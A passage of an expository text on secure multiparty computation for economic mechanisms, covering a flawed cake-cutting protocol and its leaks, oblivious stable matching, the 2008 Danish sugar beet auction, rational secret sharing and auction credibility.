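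If Emil came first, he would get 10 hours of the first stretch, Dora would get the other 2 and the second stretch, and the search would succeed. Whether the protocol finishes can therefore depend on the order in which the participants are listed.

The full Ford–Fulkerson method avoids the trap because it can take back water it has already sent. When it sends 10 units from a stretch to Dora, it also creates a reverse link with a capacity of 10 from Dora back to the stretch. From the stuck position, 8 units can flow from the source to the second stretch, to Dora, back to the first stretch, and on to Emil and the drain. This moves 8 hours of the first stretch from Dora to Emil and gives Dora the 8 hours of the second, so both end up with 10.

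The mistake could go unnoticed in the faster search for the group, which uses the same flow step. If the servers make only one pass for each candidate amount, the greedy search can fill both links into the drain only up to 6 hours each, because Dora and Emil both take time from the first stretch until it runs out. The servers would therefore settle on 6 instead of 10. With a slightly larger amount, the first stretch is empty and only the second has time left, so Emil appears to be cut off and the servers choose him as the first group. Dora could then no longer use the first stretch and would get at most 8 hours.

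#### What a repair needs

A repair has to add reverse links with secret capacities and find routes through them without revealing which ones it uses. These routes can run back and forth between people and intervals, so the servers can no longer try every combination of one interval and one person.

The test that picks out the group needs the same change, because it checks only whether a person can still draw directly on an interval with time left. Suppose the machine is free for 26 hours instead of 24, and a third person joins Dora and Emil and wants only the last 6. This person has the smallest average demand and should come first, alone. The servers test an amount slightly above 6. One possible maximum flow gives Emil that amount from the first stretch and gives Dora the rest of that stretch plus a little of the second. The first stretch then has no time left, so the test wrongly puts Emil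 in the third person's group, even though Dora could move to the second stretch and make room for him.

Secure protocols already exist for the general maximum-flow problem. Aly and colleagues adapted two standard methods, including a version of Ford–Fulkerson that always takes the route with the fewest links. When the graph's structure is secret, the number of operations grows with the fifth power of the number of points for one method and the fourth power for the other. Ehrmanntraut and Meyer (2024) designed three protocols that hide which links exist. In the protocol that ran fastest in their tests, the number of rounds grows with the cube of the number of points. If ten people each report two stretches, the cake-cutting graph has 53 points, and 53³ is about 149,000, while one pass of the greedy search looks at only 410 routes.

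The number of steps must also be the same for all inputs, because a repaired search that stopped once the flow was complete would reveal how many times it had rerouted flow. The search can return any maximum flow, since Chen, Lai and colleagues' proof of strategyproofness holds however the mechanism divides the stretches within a group, as long as each person gets the right amount of the time they want.

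### Delivering the pieces

Nobody may learn anything about the pieces until the last round is over, so the servers store how much of each interval every person gets as secret shares. Because of the doubling, the correct flow gives Dora 4 units of the third interval and 16 of the fourth, and gives Emil 20 units of the third. The servers also secretly record the size of the group in which each person had their turn, here 2. Dividing by this size gives Dora 2 hours of the third interval and 8 of the fourth, and gives Emil 10 hours of the third.

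These divisions can leave a remainder, so the servers first multiply each amount by n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to the number of people n. The group size is one of those numbers, so it divides the result exactly. The recipients then divide by n! themselves.

If several people share an interval, the servers cut it in the order of the list. In the third interval, Dora gets the piece from hour 0 to hour 2, and Emil gets the piece from hour 2 to hour 12. Dora gets all of the fourth interval, from hour 12 to hour 20. For each interval, the servers send everyone a message. If someone gets none of the interval, their message contains an empty piece located at the end of the day.

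If one person gets several neighbouring intervals whole, the servers merge them into a block to keep the points where they meet secret. For each interval or block, they open a bit that shows whether one person gets all of it. If so, they open a bit for each following interval in turn, showing whether it has the same owner, until they reach one that does not.

### What the protocol reveals

Salman and colleagues state that their protocol is perfectly secure if a majority of the parties are honest. Perfect security means that attackers who control fewer parties than the threshold learn nothing beyond their own inputs and outputs, however much computing power they have. The ideal functionality in their proof outputs only the pieces, but the protocol also opens the values in this table.

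| Opened value | What it can reveal | How to avoid opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest number of decimal places anyone needs | that somebody's wishes are so precise | agree on a grid before anyone states a preference |
| A "cheater" bit for each person | whose report was invalid | turn invalid reports into empty ones in secret |
| Largest number of stretches anyone reported | how fragmented somebody's wishes are | keep every report at the agreed upper limit |
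| After each round, whether everyone has a piece | the number of rounds | always run as many rounds as there are people |
| After each pass of the flow step, whether the flow is complete | whether the greedy search worked or, after a repair, how much rerouting it took | always run the maximum number of passes |
| In the faster group search, whether the range has shrunk to one candidate | whether the search needed an extra step | always take the extra step |
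| For each interval or block, whether one person gets all of it | which parts of the day one person gets whole | treat all intervals alike |
| Whether the next interval has the same owner | how many intervals make up each block | merge the intervals in shares |

Salman and colleagues discuss two of these leaks. They call the information revealed by the largest number of stretches "minimal and arguably benign". In an appendix, they acknowledge that the main loop "is not perfectly secure" because it discloses the number of rounds, but they suggest that this may also be harmless. However, if the loop runs for only one round, everyone learns that all the pieces have the same total length.

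The proof of security relies on a *simulator*, a program that receives only the attackers' inputs and outputs and must produce a fake record that looks exactly like what they saw. If such a program exists, the attackers cannot have learned anything from the real record beyond their inputs and outputs. Here the simulator cannot determine how many rounds to fake, as a second version of the example shows. Suppose Emil runs one of the three servers, the flow step works properly, and each person receives only their own piece. Emil again wants the first 12 hours, but Dora's wishes could be either of the following.

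| | Dora wants the first 20 hours | Dora wants only the first 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Emil's piece | hour 2 to hour 12 | hour 2 to hour 12 |
| Rounds | 1 | 2 |
| Intervals with a single owner | the fourth | the third and the fourth |
| Emil's piece arrives with | the third interval | the fourth interval |

A trusted party would tell Emil the same thing in both cases, but in the protocol he can distinguish them by the number of rounds or by the bits about single owners. The theorem is therefore false as stated. It could hold if the ideal functionality also announced the values in the first table, or if the protocol no longer opened them.

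The last row of the second table shows a leak that comes from the order of the messages, not from an opened value. The intervals are in order, so even without running a server, Emil can learn how many endpoints lie before his piece from the number of the message that contains it.

Extra rounds would hide the real number of rounds, but the servers must make sure the extra rounds have no effect. Once everyone has a piece, all the groups carry the penalty, and the search would choose Dora and Emil again. Their recorded group size would rise from 2 to 4, which would halve both pieces. The servers can prevent this by multiplying the chosen group by a secret bit that is 0 when nobody is waiting.

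Hiding the owners takes more work. The servers could treat every interval as if several people might share it, and collect each person's endpoints in a list instead of sending them one interval at a time. They could then sort the list while it is still secret-shared, replace any two equal neighbours with the end of the day, 24, and sort again. If Dora got 0 to 12 and 12 to 20, her list would change from 0, 12, 12, 20 to 0, 20, 24, 24. She would learn that she has one block, but not where its parts met or which intervals they were.

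### Hiding who proposes to whom

Matching is harder to make oblivious, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. In the Gale–Shapley procedure, for example, students apply to hospitals that have one place each, starting with their favourite. Each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. The final matching is *stable*, meaning that no student and hospital both prefer each other to their assigned partners.

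Servers that run this procedure must hide which student is applying, to which hospital, and how far down their list that student has got. They must also hide the total number of applications, because if n students make only n applications, everyone has got their first choice. There can be up to n² applications, and scanning all n² preferences for each one would take on the order of n⁴ steps.

*Secure Stable Matching at Scale* (Doerner, Evans and shelat, 2016) avoids the scan by relying on the procedure reading each student's list in order and never reading an entry twice. Two servers merge all the lists into one and shuffle it into an order that neither knows. Each entry contains the hidden position of the same student's next choice. To read an entry, the servers open its position and fetch it. The positions look random and none repeats, so they reveal neither the student nor the hospital.

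The servers always read n² entries. Once the matching is complete, they follow a chain of dummy entries that they shuffled in with the real ones. With three students and three hospitals, there are 9 real entries and 6 dummies, and the servers read 9 of these 15. Stopping early would save time, but Doerner and colleagues find it hard to say exactly what an early stop would leak, so they keep all n² reads.

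The servers also need to look up each hospital's current match, possibly many times. They keep the matches in an *oblivious RAM*, a form of storage that moves its contents around so that the locations the servers access do not reveal which entry they are using.

Doerner and colleagues matched 512 students with 512 hospitals in under 48 minutes, compared with more than 33 hours for the best earlier method. They also adapted the procedure that assigns medical graduates to residencies in the United States, and simulated the 2016 match with 35,476 applicants and 4,836 programmes. The simulation took just over 18 hours and cost less than $16 in rented computing time. They used random preferences, which did not affect the running time because an oblivious program takes equally long for any preferences.

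The real residency match lets couples link their choices to end up near each other. When a couple's match falls through, applicants whom the couple had displaced start again from the top of their lists. Doerner and colleagues' structure does not allow this, because reading an entry a second time would reveal that the same student was applying again. Reshuffling the list each time would be too slow. With couples, the number of steps also has no fixed limit, so the servers would have no set length to pad the procedure to.

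## The Danish sugar beet auction of 2008

In January 2008, 1,229 Danish farmers bid in an auction of sugar beet contracts, and three laptops computed the price without reconstructing the bids. Bogetoft and colleagues, who built the system, knew of no earlier large-scale practical use of secure multiparty computation.

### Why the contracts had to move

Danish farmers could sell their sugar beet only to Danisco, under contracts that fixed how much each farmer had the right and the duty to deliver. An agreement between Danisco and DKS, the growers' association, normally prohibited farmers from selling these contracts separately from their land. The two organisations lifted the ban for 2003 alone, to move production closer to the factories, but growers on the islands of Zealand and Møn could buy contracts only after growers in two favoured areas had filled certain quotas. According to the Danish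 Competition Council's *Structural agreement concerning sugar beets* (2003), this violated competition law, and ending the ban was desirable in the long run.

An EU reform then cut the price of white sugar by 36% and of beets by about 40% between 2006 and 2009, and Danisco closed one of its three factories. Many growers near the closed factory wanted to sell their contracts. Bogetoft, Boye and colleagues (2007), in *Reallocating sugar beet contracts*, modelled the farms' production, their transport costs and the other crops they could grow. According to Bogetoft, Damgaard and colleagues in *SIMAP kontraktbørs*, moving contracts to the most efficient farms could have more than doubled the growers' total profit even at the old prices, without any grower having to farm better.

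Danisco and DKS allowed freer trade in their agreement for 2006 to 2010, but there was still no marketplace. According to Pagter's *Secure Simple Efficient*, growers found each other through printed advertisements and personal connections. With about 3,000 potential traders, nobody could see how much was for sale at a given price, and a buyer and seller who would both have gained from a deal might each hold out for a better partner. A *double auction* solves both problems by collecting everyone's offers to buy and sell and finding a single price at which demand equals supply.

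### Three organisations in place of an auctioneer

Growers did not want Danisco to run the auction, because it could use their bids against them when it renegotiated the contracts. But Danisco would not accept an auction run without it, which ruled out DKS as sole auctioneer, because Danisco kept the records of what each farmer could deliver, which changed frequently under EU rules, and some of the contracts were security for farmers' debts to the company.

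Paying a consultancy to do the job would have been very expensive. Danisco and DKS would still have had to agree on who could see the bids and when, and who would be liable for a leak. Bogetoft and colleagues thought these negotiations might have stopped the project.

Three servers therefore did the auctioneer's job, with a threshold of two. Danisco, DKS and SIMAP, the publicly funded research project that had developed the system, each ran one.

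The protocol assumed that all three parties were semi-honest. None seriously suspected the others of sabotage, and none wanted the responsibility of storing everyone's bids. The designers describe semi-honest security as a way for an organisation to "choose not to know" sensitive data. The parties could have had stronger protection, since Bogetoft and colleagues had estimated in 2005 that detecting a server that broke the rules would multiply the computation required by only a small constant factor.

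The designers also did not guard against malicious bidders, because the farmers wanted the auction to work and could not easily replace the official bidding program.

The designers considered a simpler scheme, in which one organisation would collect bids encrypted for a second one, shuffle them, and pass them on without names. The second organisation would decrypt the bids and compute the price. It would not know who had made each bid, but it would see how much farmers wanted to buy and sell at every price. With this information, Danisco could, for example, work out how much to charge growers for an expansion of its processing capacity. The designers could not say how serious this danger was, so they chose full MPC to avoid having to assess it.

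### What a farmer submitted

Bidding ran from 17 December 2007 to 7 January 2008. Prices were in kroner per ton of sugar in the beets. A farmer could make up to five offers to buy and set a minimum selling price for each contract they held. In the designers' example, a farmer called Hansen wants to buy 100 tons if the price is 700 kroner or less, but 300 tons if it is 400 or less. Hansen also offers to sell one contract at 1,200 or more and another at 1,500 or more.

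Danisco Sugar's *Kontraktbørs for sukkerroekontrakter* (2007), a newsletter to growers, advised buyers to bid the most they were willing to pay. It advised sellers to ask a price low enough that, if the contract did not sell, they would accept growing the beets. A farmer who did not sell or lease out a contract had to fulfil it in 2008 or risk a claim for damages. Those determined to stop growing beets could ask for the minimum, 1 krone per ton.

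Most farmers bid from home. They logged in through Danisco's website for growers and downloaded a small program and the servers' public keys. The program turned each farmer's offers into lists of quantities at 4,000 possible prices, hid the lists so that each server could later derive its own shares, and sent them to a database. This took up to a minute on some computers. The three servers stayed offline until the bidding was over (Talviste, 2015, *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*).

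The arrangement protected bids only after they had entered the program. The program came from SIMAP's web server, so farmers had to trust the project not to send them a version that leaked what they typed. Growers who had not signed up for Danisco's online service received paper forms to post back. The newsletter asked them to do so early to leave time for typing in the bids, and whoever typed them in could read them.

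### Finding the price

The servers' task is easier to follow with four prices instead of 4,000. Suppose Frida and Gustav want to buy. Hanne wants to sell a 30-ton contract at any price, and Ivar wants to sell two 20-ton contracts, one at 200 kroner or more and the other at 400 kroner or more.

| Tons at a price of | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frida would buy | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
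| Gustav would buy | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| **Total demand** | 70 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Hanne would sell | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Ivar would sell | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total supply** | 30 | 50 | 50 | 70 |

Each server adds up its shares in each column to get a share of each total. The servers then look for the highest price at which demand is at least as large as supply. As the price rises, demand can only fall and supply can only grow, so each comparison rules out half of the remaining prices.

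1. The servers compare the totals at 300 and open the answer, which is that demand is smaller than supply. The price must be 100 or 200.
2. They compare the totals at 200 and find that demand is at least as large as supply. The price is therefore 200.
3. They open each farmer's entry for 200. Frida buys 30 tons, Gustav buys 20, Hanne sells 30 and Ivar sells 20.

With 4,000 prices, the search takes about 12 comparisons, because halving 4,000 twelve times leaves a single price.

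The servers' steps depend on the bids, since they test 200 only because demand fell short at 300. Unlike in the cake-cutting protocol, this reveals nothing beyond the result. Anyone who knows that 200 is the highest price at which demand covers supply also knows that demand falls short at 300 and does not at 100. The servers never open the totals they compare, so nobody learns that demand at 300 was 30 tons.

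Danisco learns how much each farmer trades at the final price, because it needs these quantities to update the contracts. For example, it learns that Frida bought 30 tons at a price of 200, but not that she would have bought 10 tons at 300 or 50 tons at 100.

#### When demand and supply do not match

Suppose Gustav wanted 25 tons instead of 20 at a price of 200. Demand would then exceed supply by 5 tons at 200 and fall 20 tons short of supply at 300, so no price would balance the market. ERCIM News shows a screenshot of such a case, with volumes far smaller than those in the real auction. In the screenshot, buyers want 2,349 tons at the best available price and sellers offer about 2,057.

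The real system therefore searched for both the highest price at which demand covers supply (here 200) and the lowest price at which supply covers demand (here 300). The organisations then applied rules they had agreed beforehand. The 2005 design suggested choosing the price with the smallest gap (here 200), then either rationing the buyers or slightly changing the total amount of production rights. The 2008 system could also open individual bids to help settle the price, in which case the three organisations could learn more about those farmers than what they bought or sold.

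#### Why one farmer could hardly move the price

A double auction is not strategyproof. In the example, suppose Frida values her first 10 tons at 300 kroner each and the next 20 at 200. If she bids truthfully, she pays 200 per ton and gains 1,000 kroner, all of it on the first 10 tons. If she instead claims to want only 10 tons at any price up to 300, total demand at 100 drops to 30 tons, which equals supply, so the price falls to 100 and she gains 2,000 kroner.

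Frida can do this because there are only four traders. With more than a thousand, one farmer's quantity has very little effect on the price, so the best bid is practically the true one. Bogetoft and colleagues reported in 2005 that double auctions worked almost efficiently in experiments with as few as two or three buyers and the same number of sellers. They also noted that attempts to make a double auction fully truthful and efficient usually result in buyers paying more or less than sellers receive. This imbalance also shrinks as the market grows.

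### The run on 14 January

A week after bidding closed, the three organisations connected their laptops to the database and to each other over a local network. A representative of each organisation had its private keys on a password-protected USB stick, and started the computation by inserting the stick into their laptop and typing the password.

Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) reports about 2,400 bids, or about two per farmer. Each bid contained 4,000 quantities, so the servers processed about 9 million numbers. The computation took about thirty minutes, and production rights for about 25,000 tons of sugar changed owners. The buyers paid DKS, which passed the money on to the sellers.

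Growers had to settle all contracts for the 2008 season by 15 January, so a farmer whose contract did not sell at the auction had at most a day left to find a private buyer or a tenant.

#### What took the time

The designers did not take detailed timings during the auction, because they thought it wrong to compute anything they had not told the participants about. Instead, they timed the same laptops on random bids from 100 to 3,000 simulated farmers. The computation took at most 15 minutes with up to 500 farmers and less than 90 minutes with 3,000.

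With about 500 or more farmers, the servers spent more time converting the encrypted lists into shares than searching for the price. An additional farmer can add up to 8,000 numbers to convert but adds no comparisons. In the real auction, each server had to generate two masks for every number, about 18 million masks in all. These covered all 4,000 prices, even though the search used only a few of them.

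*Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2007) predicted that the auction would take about 10 seconds once the bids were in, even with up to 5,000 bidders. The actual computation took about 180 times as long. The estimate may have covered only the search. Even on the slower prototype of 2005, one comparison between three servers took about 4 seconds, so 12 comparisons would have taken less than a minute. The designers concluded that the best way to speed up the system was to replace the standard encryption tools they had used to convert the bids.

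### Later auctions

Danisco and DKS were satisfied and soon repeated the auction. According to Partisia, a company that Damgård co-founded, it ran every year until 2015, when it was no longer needed.

It is hard to say how much of this success came from secrecy. Denmark needed an exchange for the contracts, and Bogetoft and colleagues acknowledge that the chance to get a cheap electronic one, "secure or not", was a major reason for the two organisations to try it. In the survey after the bidding, 86% of the farmers were satisfied with the confidentiality, though the designers doubted that most of them knew what MPC was. Danisco and DKS told the designers that the security policy was easy to explain to farmers when nobody would have access to the bids.

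The first auction also did not show that MPC could pay for itself, because a research team had built the system for free. The designers replied that such a system needs to be developed only once, so the cost can be spread over many auctions. Talviste describes a commercial service that works similarly, Energiauktion.dk, which buys electricity for small and medium-sized Danish companies. Its servers run in Amazon's cloud and communicate over the public internet instead of a local network.

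## Whether truthful reporting survives the protocol

A mechanism stays strategyproof when servers replace the coordinator, provided nothing changes except who does the arithmetic. Let f(r, s) again be the mechanism's outcome when one participant reports r and the others report s, and let π(r, s) be the outcome that the protocol delivers. If π(r, s) = f(r, s) for every r and s, the strategyproofness of f immediately gives

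v(π(v, s)) ≥ v(π(r, s)).

Any lie that paid off under the protocol would also have paid off with an honest coordinator, and no such lie exists.

### The proof for cake cutting

Salman and colleagues use this argument for their protocol, which imitates a mechanism already known to be strategyproof. They check one step separately because the original mechanism lacks it. In that step, participants state how many separate stretches of time they want and the protocol announces the largest number, so someone might try to gain by misstating theirs.

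In the earlier example, Ana wants one stretch of machine time and Cleo wants two. If Ana claims three, every report grows to three stretches and the computation takes longer, but the pieces stay the same. If Cleo claims only one, she has to leave out her second stretch, or the checks will mark her as a cheater. Everyone else can still report everything they want, so her claim has the same effect as reporting fewer stretches in the original mechanism, which cannot help her.

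The argument depends on the protocol returning exactly the mechanism's outcome, but the greedy flow step can get stuck and return a different one. In the example of Dora and Emil, Dora can use the first 20 hours of the day and Emil the first 12. When the step gets stuck, an honest Dora gets at most 8 hours instead of 10. If she claims to want only hours 10 to 20, the search gives Emil the first 10 hours and Dora the next 10, all of which she can use. She therefore gains at least 2 hours by lying, although the mechanism itself is strategyproof.

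The proof also assumes that the parties running the computation follow their instructions. The checks on reports detect invalid preferences, but not a server that misbehaves later.

### What a participant can do besides report

With a trusted coordinator, a participant's only decision is what to report. Canetti and colleagues warn that hiding the reports without a mediator or physical devices gives participants more possible strategies. This allows threats and can considerably weaken a mechanism's strategic properties.

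Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo run the three servers themselves. Ben announces that he will switch off his server if the largest number of stretches is more than one. Multiplication needs all three servers, so nobody would get any time. If Cleo believes him, she does better to report only her first stretch. Ben might be bluffing, since he would lose his own piece too, but strategyproofness is meant to let Cleo report truthfully without guessing what he will do. With a coordinator, Ben could not make his behaviour depend on Cleo's report, because he would send his own without seeing anything.

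Reporting truthfully is still Cleo's best choice whatever the others report, provided they follow the protocol. This is weaker than the original guarantee, which held whatever the others did.

Participants can also pool their shares to read someone's report. A strategyproof mechanism withstands this better than others. A bidder in a second-price auction who learns every rival's bid in advance still can't do better than bidding truthfully, while a bidder in a first-price auction who learns that the next-highest bid is 40 could lower a bid of 48 to 41. Pooling can still do harm after the auction if a supplier or rival uses what it learned.

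These problems are smaller when bidders submit their shares once and leave, as the Danish farmers did. Bidders can then send a report or a malformed message, but they cannot react to events during the computation. The organisations that run the servers can still react, so they need a reason to complete the computation honestly.

### Why a selfish party keeps its share

After the servers compute a result, each holds a share of it, and they must send each other their shares to open it. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, asked whether selfish parties would send their shares if each wants first to learn the secret and second to have as few others as possible learn it.

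With three parties and a threshold of two, and everyone sending at the same moment, you face these possibilities.

| Others who send their shares | If you withhold yours | If you send yours |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | nobody learns the secret | the other two learn it, but you do not |
| One | you and the other silent party learn it | everyone learns it |
| Both | everyone learns it | everyone learns it |

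Withholding a share is never worse for a party than sending it, and is sometimes better. Every party can reason this way, so nobody sends a share. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma and illustrates it with heirs who each hold a share of the location of a pot of gold.

Adding more rounds does not help if everyone knows which round is last. Nobody has a reason to send anything useful in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague proved that no protocol with a known maximum length can work under these preferences, whether the parties are opening a secret or computing a function. All the standard MPC protocols of the time had such a maximum.

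#### Tossing coins

Their remedy is to keep the parties from knowing which attempt will succeed. In a first version for three parties who must all contribute, each tosses a coin and sends their share only if it lands heads. Everyone then shows their coin. If nobody has learned the secret and nobody has cheated, an issuer hands out fresh shares and they try again. If someone with heads has withheld a share, the others stop for good.

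A cheater learns the secret alone only if both of the others also tossed heads, which happens a quarter of the time. If learning the secret with everyone else is worth 10, learning it alone is worth 30, and nobody learning it is worth 0, then cheating is worth 7.5 on average and honesty is worth 10.

In this version, if exactly two coins land heads, the third party receives both shares and learns the secret without cheating. Halpern and Teague therefore let the parties find out whether the number of heads is odd, without seeing one another's coins. Each party sends its share only if the number is odd and its own coin shows heads. When the number is odd, either all three parties send their shares, or only one does and nobody learns anything.

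The repair makes cheating more tempting. If your coin shows heads and the total is odd, the other two coins match, so with fair coins there is a 50% chance that both are heads, and cheating would bring 15 on average. If the coins land heads only 40% of the time, that chance falls to about 31%, and cheating would bring about 9.2. But all three coins then land heads in only 6.4% of attempts, so the parties need about 16 attempts on average.

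#### Coalitions

In a mechanism run by servers, no issuer hands out new shares. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) have the parties produce them jointly. In each attempt, a secure computation gives everyone shares of either the real result or a zero, and nobody knows which until they combine the shares. If they get a zero, they try again, and if a share is missing, they stop. With the payoffs above, a party gains nothing by cheating as long as the real result appears in no more than one attempt in three.

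This method works for two parties, which Halpern and Teague had thought impossible. Gordon and Katz (2006) also concluded in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* that the two-party case is possible. Halpern and Teague had overlooked that a party might send a share without knowing whether it is useful.

Abraham and colleagues also consider parties who deviate together. They call a protocol *k-resilient* if no group of up to k parties can make even one of its members better off by deviating. Their results for computing a function among n parties depend on k.

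| Largest coalition | What the designer must know | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than a third of the parties | nothing about the size of anyone's gains | 2 |
| fewer than half | a bound on what cheating could gain | 2 |
| all but one | a bound on what cheating could gain; the method also relies on cryptography | more as cheating becomes more tempting |

In the first case, the honest parties hold enough correct shares to rebuild the result and fix any false ones. If two shares are enough to rebuild the result and one party lies, this takes four parties. Three parties can see that their shares do not lie on one line, but not which share is false, so they need extra numbers to check each other's shares.

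The designer needs to know people's gains, which is a serious weakness because those gains are private. *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* proves that two parties cannot avoid this dependence, although larger groups can. The results of Abraham and colleagues also require messages to arrive on time, because otherwise a slow party looks like a cheat.

These preferences do not fit every mechanism. A winning bidder who alone knows the result of an auction still needs the seller to hand over the lot. The theory applies more directly when the result is itself valuable information, as when rival companies compute a statistic from their combined data. Participants in such a computation may lie even to a trusted party. Suppose each participant holds a private bit and the group wants to know whether the number of 1s is odd. If you report the opposite of your bit, everyone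 else gets the wrong answer, and you can correct it by flipping the result. Rational secret sharing does not remove this reason to lie.

A bidder might also value learning an auction's result early because quitting and restarting could bring a better price. In Ferreira's free option, for example, a seller's friend quits after learning who won. A designer who uses coin tosses or zeros has to count this gain as part of the reward for cheating.

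### Envelopes and a ballot box

Most MPC protocols give large groups powers that they would not have with a trusted party. Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali (2010), in *Perfect Implementation*, point out that in the honest-majority protocols of Goldreich and colleagues, a colluding majority can force any result it wants without anyone noticing. Even small groups may find new ways to coordinate as they exchange the protocol's messages. *Perfect Implementation* therefore requires more than keeping truthful reporting an equilibrium, because the protocol might still add other equilibria or help a group collude.

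They ask for a protocol that matches the original mechanism in three respects:

- Each participant's possible strategies correspond one to one with those in the mechanism and lead to the same outcomes.
- Every group of participants learns exactly what it would have learned from the mechanism.
- The number of steps grows only in proportion to the work of computing the outcome.

The last condition rules out a simple solution for two people. A mediator could put the outcome for each possible pair of reports in its own envelope and lay the envelopes out in a grid. One person would secretly rearrange the rows and the other the columns to bring the right envelope to the corner. But if each report were 150 bits long, the grid would need 2³⁰⁰ envelopes, more than there are elementary particles in the universe.

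Izmalkov and colleagues prove that every mechanism has a protocol that meets all three conditions. The protocol uses identical envelopes, larger envelopes that hold several small ones, and a machine that shuffles them like a lottery drum. Each participant encodes their report in sealed envelopes, five for every bit, and everyone hands their envelopes over at the same time. A mediator then carries out a fixed procedure in front of them. Because participants have no later moves, they cannot quit halfway, signal to each other or carry out a threat like Ben's.

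The mediator computes by rearranging envelopes that hold the numbers 1 to 5 in some order. One of the basic steps *inverts* a hidden order. For example, suppose three envelopes contain 2, 3, 1.

1. The mediator publicly fills three new envelopes with 1, 2, 3 and puts each one in a larger envelope with one from the hidden row. The pairs are (2, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3).
2. The machine shuffles the larger envelopes. Suppose the pairs come out as (3, 2), (1, 3), (2, 1).
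3. The mediator opens the larger envelopes, and then the first small envelope of each pair. Everyone sees 3, 1, 2. Because of the shuffle, every order was equally likely, so this reveals nothing.
4. The mediator rearranges the unopened envelopes so that their opened partners would read 1, 2, 3. They now contain 3, 1, 2, which gives the positions of 1, 2 and 3 in the original row.

With five numbers, this step takes 14 physical operations, and combining two hidden orders takes 27. Izmalkov and colleagues combine such steps into logical operations that can compute any outcome. Even a small auction would probably take thousands of operations by hand.

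The participants also have to be in the same room, watching that nobody opens an envelope. People already trust shuffling machines with high stakes in casinos and lotteries, but Abraham and colleagues doubt that anyone can build the envelopes and ballot boxes the method requires. The method suits a board meeting better than a group of 1,229 farmers, but it shows that hiding reports need not change the game if the participants are in the same room and have a trustworthy shuffling machine.

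### Checking a price that nobody can recompute

Publishing all the bids lets anyone check the price, but when the bids stay hidden, the winner of the second-price auction cannot tell whether 49 is a real rival bid. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a departure from the rules *safe* if what each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction. An auction is *credible* if no safe departure leaves the auctioneer better off than following the rules.

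"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" studies auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue when only the winner pays and bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution. Such an auction can have any two of these properties but not all three: each bidder acts only once, bidding truthfully is the best strategy, and the auctioneer has no reason to cheat. The auctioneer can have reason to cheat in a sealed second-price auction, truthful bidding is not the best strategy in a sealed first-price auction, and bidders may have to act more than once in an ascending auction.

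An example shows why the ascending auction deters cheating by the auctioneer. Suppose a bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only one bidder remains when the price reaches 60. The auctioneer can sell for 60 or invent a rival to push the price to 70, which succeeds three quarters of the time and brings 52.5 on average. But if only one bidder remains at 40, pushing the price to 50 succeeds five times in six and brings about 41.7 on average, so cheating is profitable. The auction therefore deters cheating only if the seller announces the best minimum price in advance, which here is 50.

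The first-price auction is credible only if bidders know the right minimum price. If that price depends on the seller's private costs, an auctioneer can open one bid and quote it to another bidder as the minimum, and neither bidder can detect this.

Secret sharing keeps useful information about the bids from a cheat, who can still change the result. In the auction on shares, the servers compute the final price by adding a product to the previous second-highest bid. For the bids of 30, 50 and 40, the price is 30 + 10 = 40. Suppose the seller runs the first server, whose local number counts three times in the product. If that server adds 3 to its number before resharing it, the product becomes 19 and the price becomes 49. The other servers don't notice because all the shares look valid.

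The seller's server cannot see the winner's bid of 50, so it has to guess how much to add. Adding 4 instead of 3 would raise the price to 52, and the winner would know something was wrong. Secrecy therefore makes this fraud riskier, but a small increase is still likely to go unnoticed.

Commitments to the shares expose such fraud, as long as enough of the servers are honest. To convince outsiders too, the servers can publish commitments to the bids and a zero-knowledge proof that the announced winner and price follow from those bids. Bidders can then check that their own commitment is on the list and that the proof is correct. Canetti and colleagues use similar proofs for a hidden pricing rule. The buyer in their protocol still sends a single report, so the buyer's strategies do not change.

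Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg used commitments in 2020 to get around Akbarpour and Li's three-way conflict. Their two-round auction maximises revenue and makes truthful bidding the best strategy, and the auctioneer cannot profit from cheating without breaking the cryptography. But bidders must open their commitments in the second round, so the auctioneer still learns the bids. An auction that must also keep losing bids permanently secret needs proofs or servers that compute on shares.

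### Whether secrecy helps bidding rings

Proofs of correctness do not stop bidders from agreeing on false reports. Whether hidden bids make such agreements easier depends on the payment rule.

Suppose the second and third bidders in a first-price auction, who value the lot at 50 and 40, form a ring. They agree that the second will offer 31, just enough to beat the first bidder's 30, and the third will stay out. The third bidder can break the agreement by secretly offering 32, for a gain of 8. If the auctioneer announces the winner, the second bidder knows whom to punish next time. If losers learn only that they lost, the second bidder can't tell whether the third bidder or a newcomer won. Akbarpour and Li mention this as one justification for auction houses keeping winners' names secret.

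In a second-price auction, the ring hardly needs to monitor its members, because the second bidder still bids 50 and the third would have to pay 50 to win an item it values at 40. Hiding the result therefore does little to break up this ring.

Members of a ring may also ask each other for proof of what they bid. A bidder who has published a hash can prove the bid by revealing it and the random number. Shamir shares sent over private channels don't provide such proof. In the earlier example, the first server received 11 as its share of a bid of 7. If a ring controls this server, a bidder can mislead the ring by claiming to have bid 30 and showing it the line 30 + 82x, which also gives 11 modulo 101 at x = 1. To check the claim, the ring would need a second server, and with two servers it could read every bid anyway.

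Secrecy also hides collusion from the seller and from competition authorities, who look for suspicious patterns in losing bids. The servers could run an agreed test for such patterns on the shares and reveal only the result. But the designer would have to choose the test before the auction, when colluding bidders can still adapt to it.

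## What privacy costs in computation and communication

An ordinary computer picks the winner and the price from 1,024 bids in a fraction of a millisecond. Servers that hold the same bids as secret shares take far longer, because they exchange messages for every multiplication. A designer can estimate the slowdown before writing any code.

### Estimating a cost

1. Count the multiplications, including those inside each comparison. Additions cost almost nothing, so leave them out.
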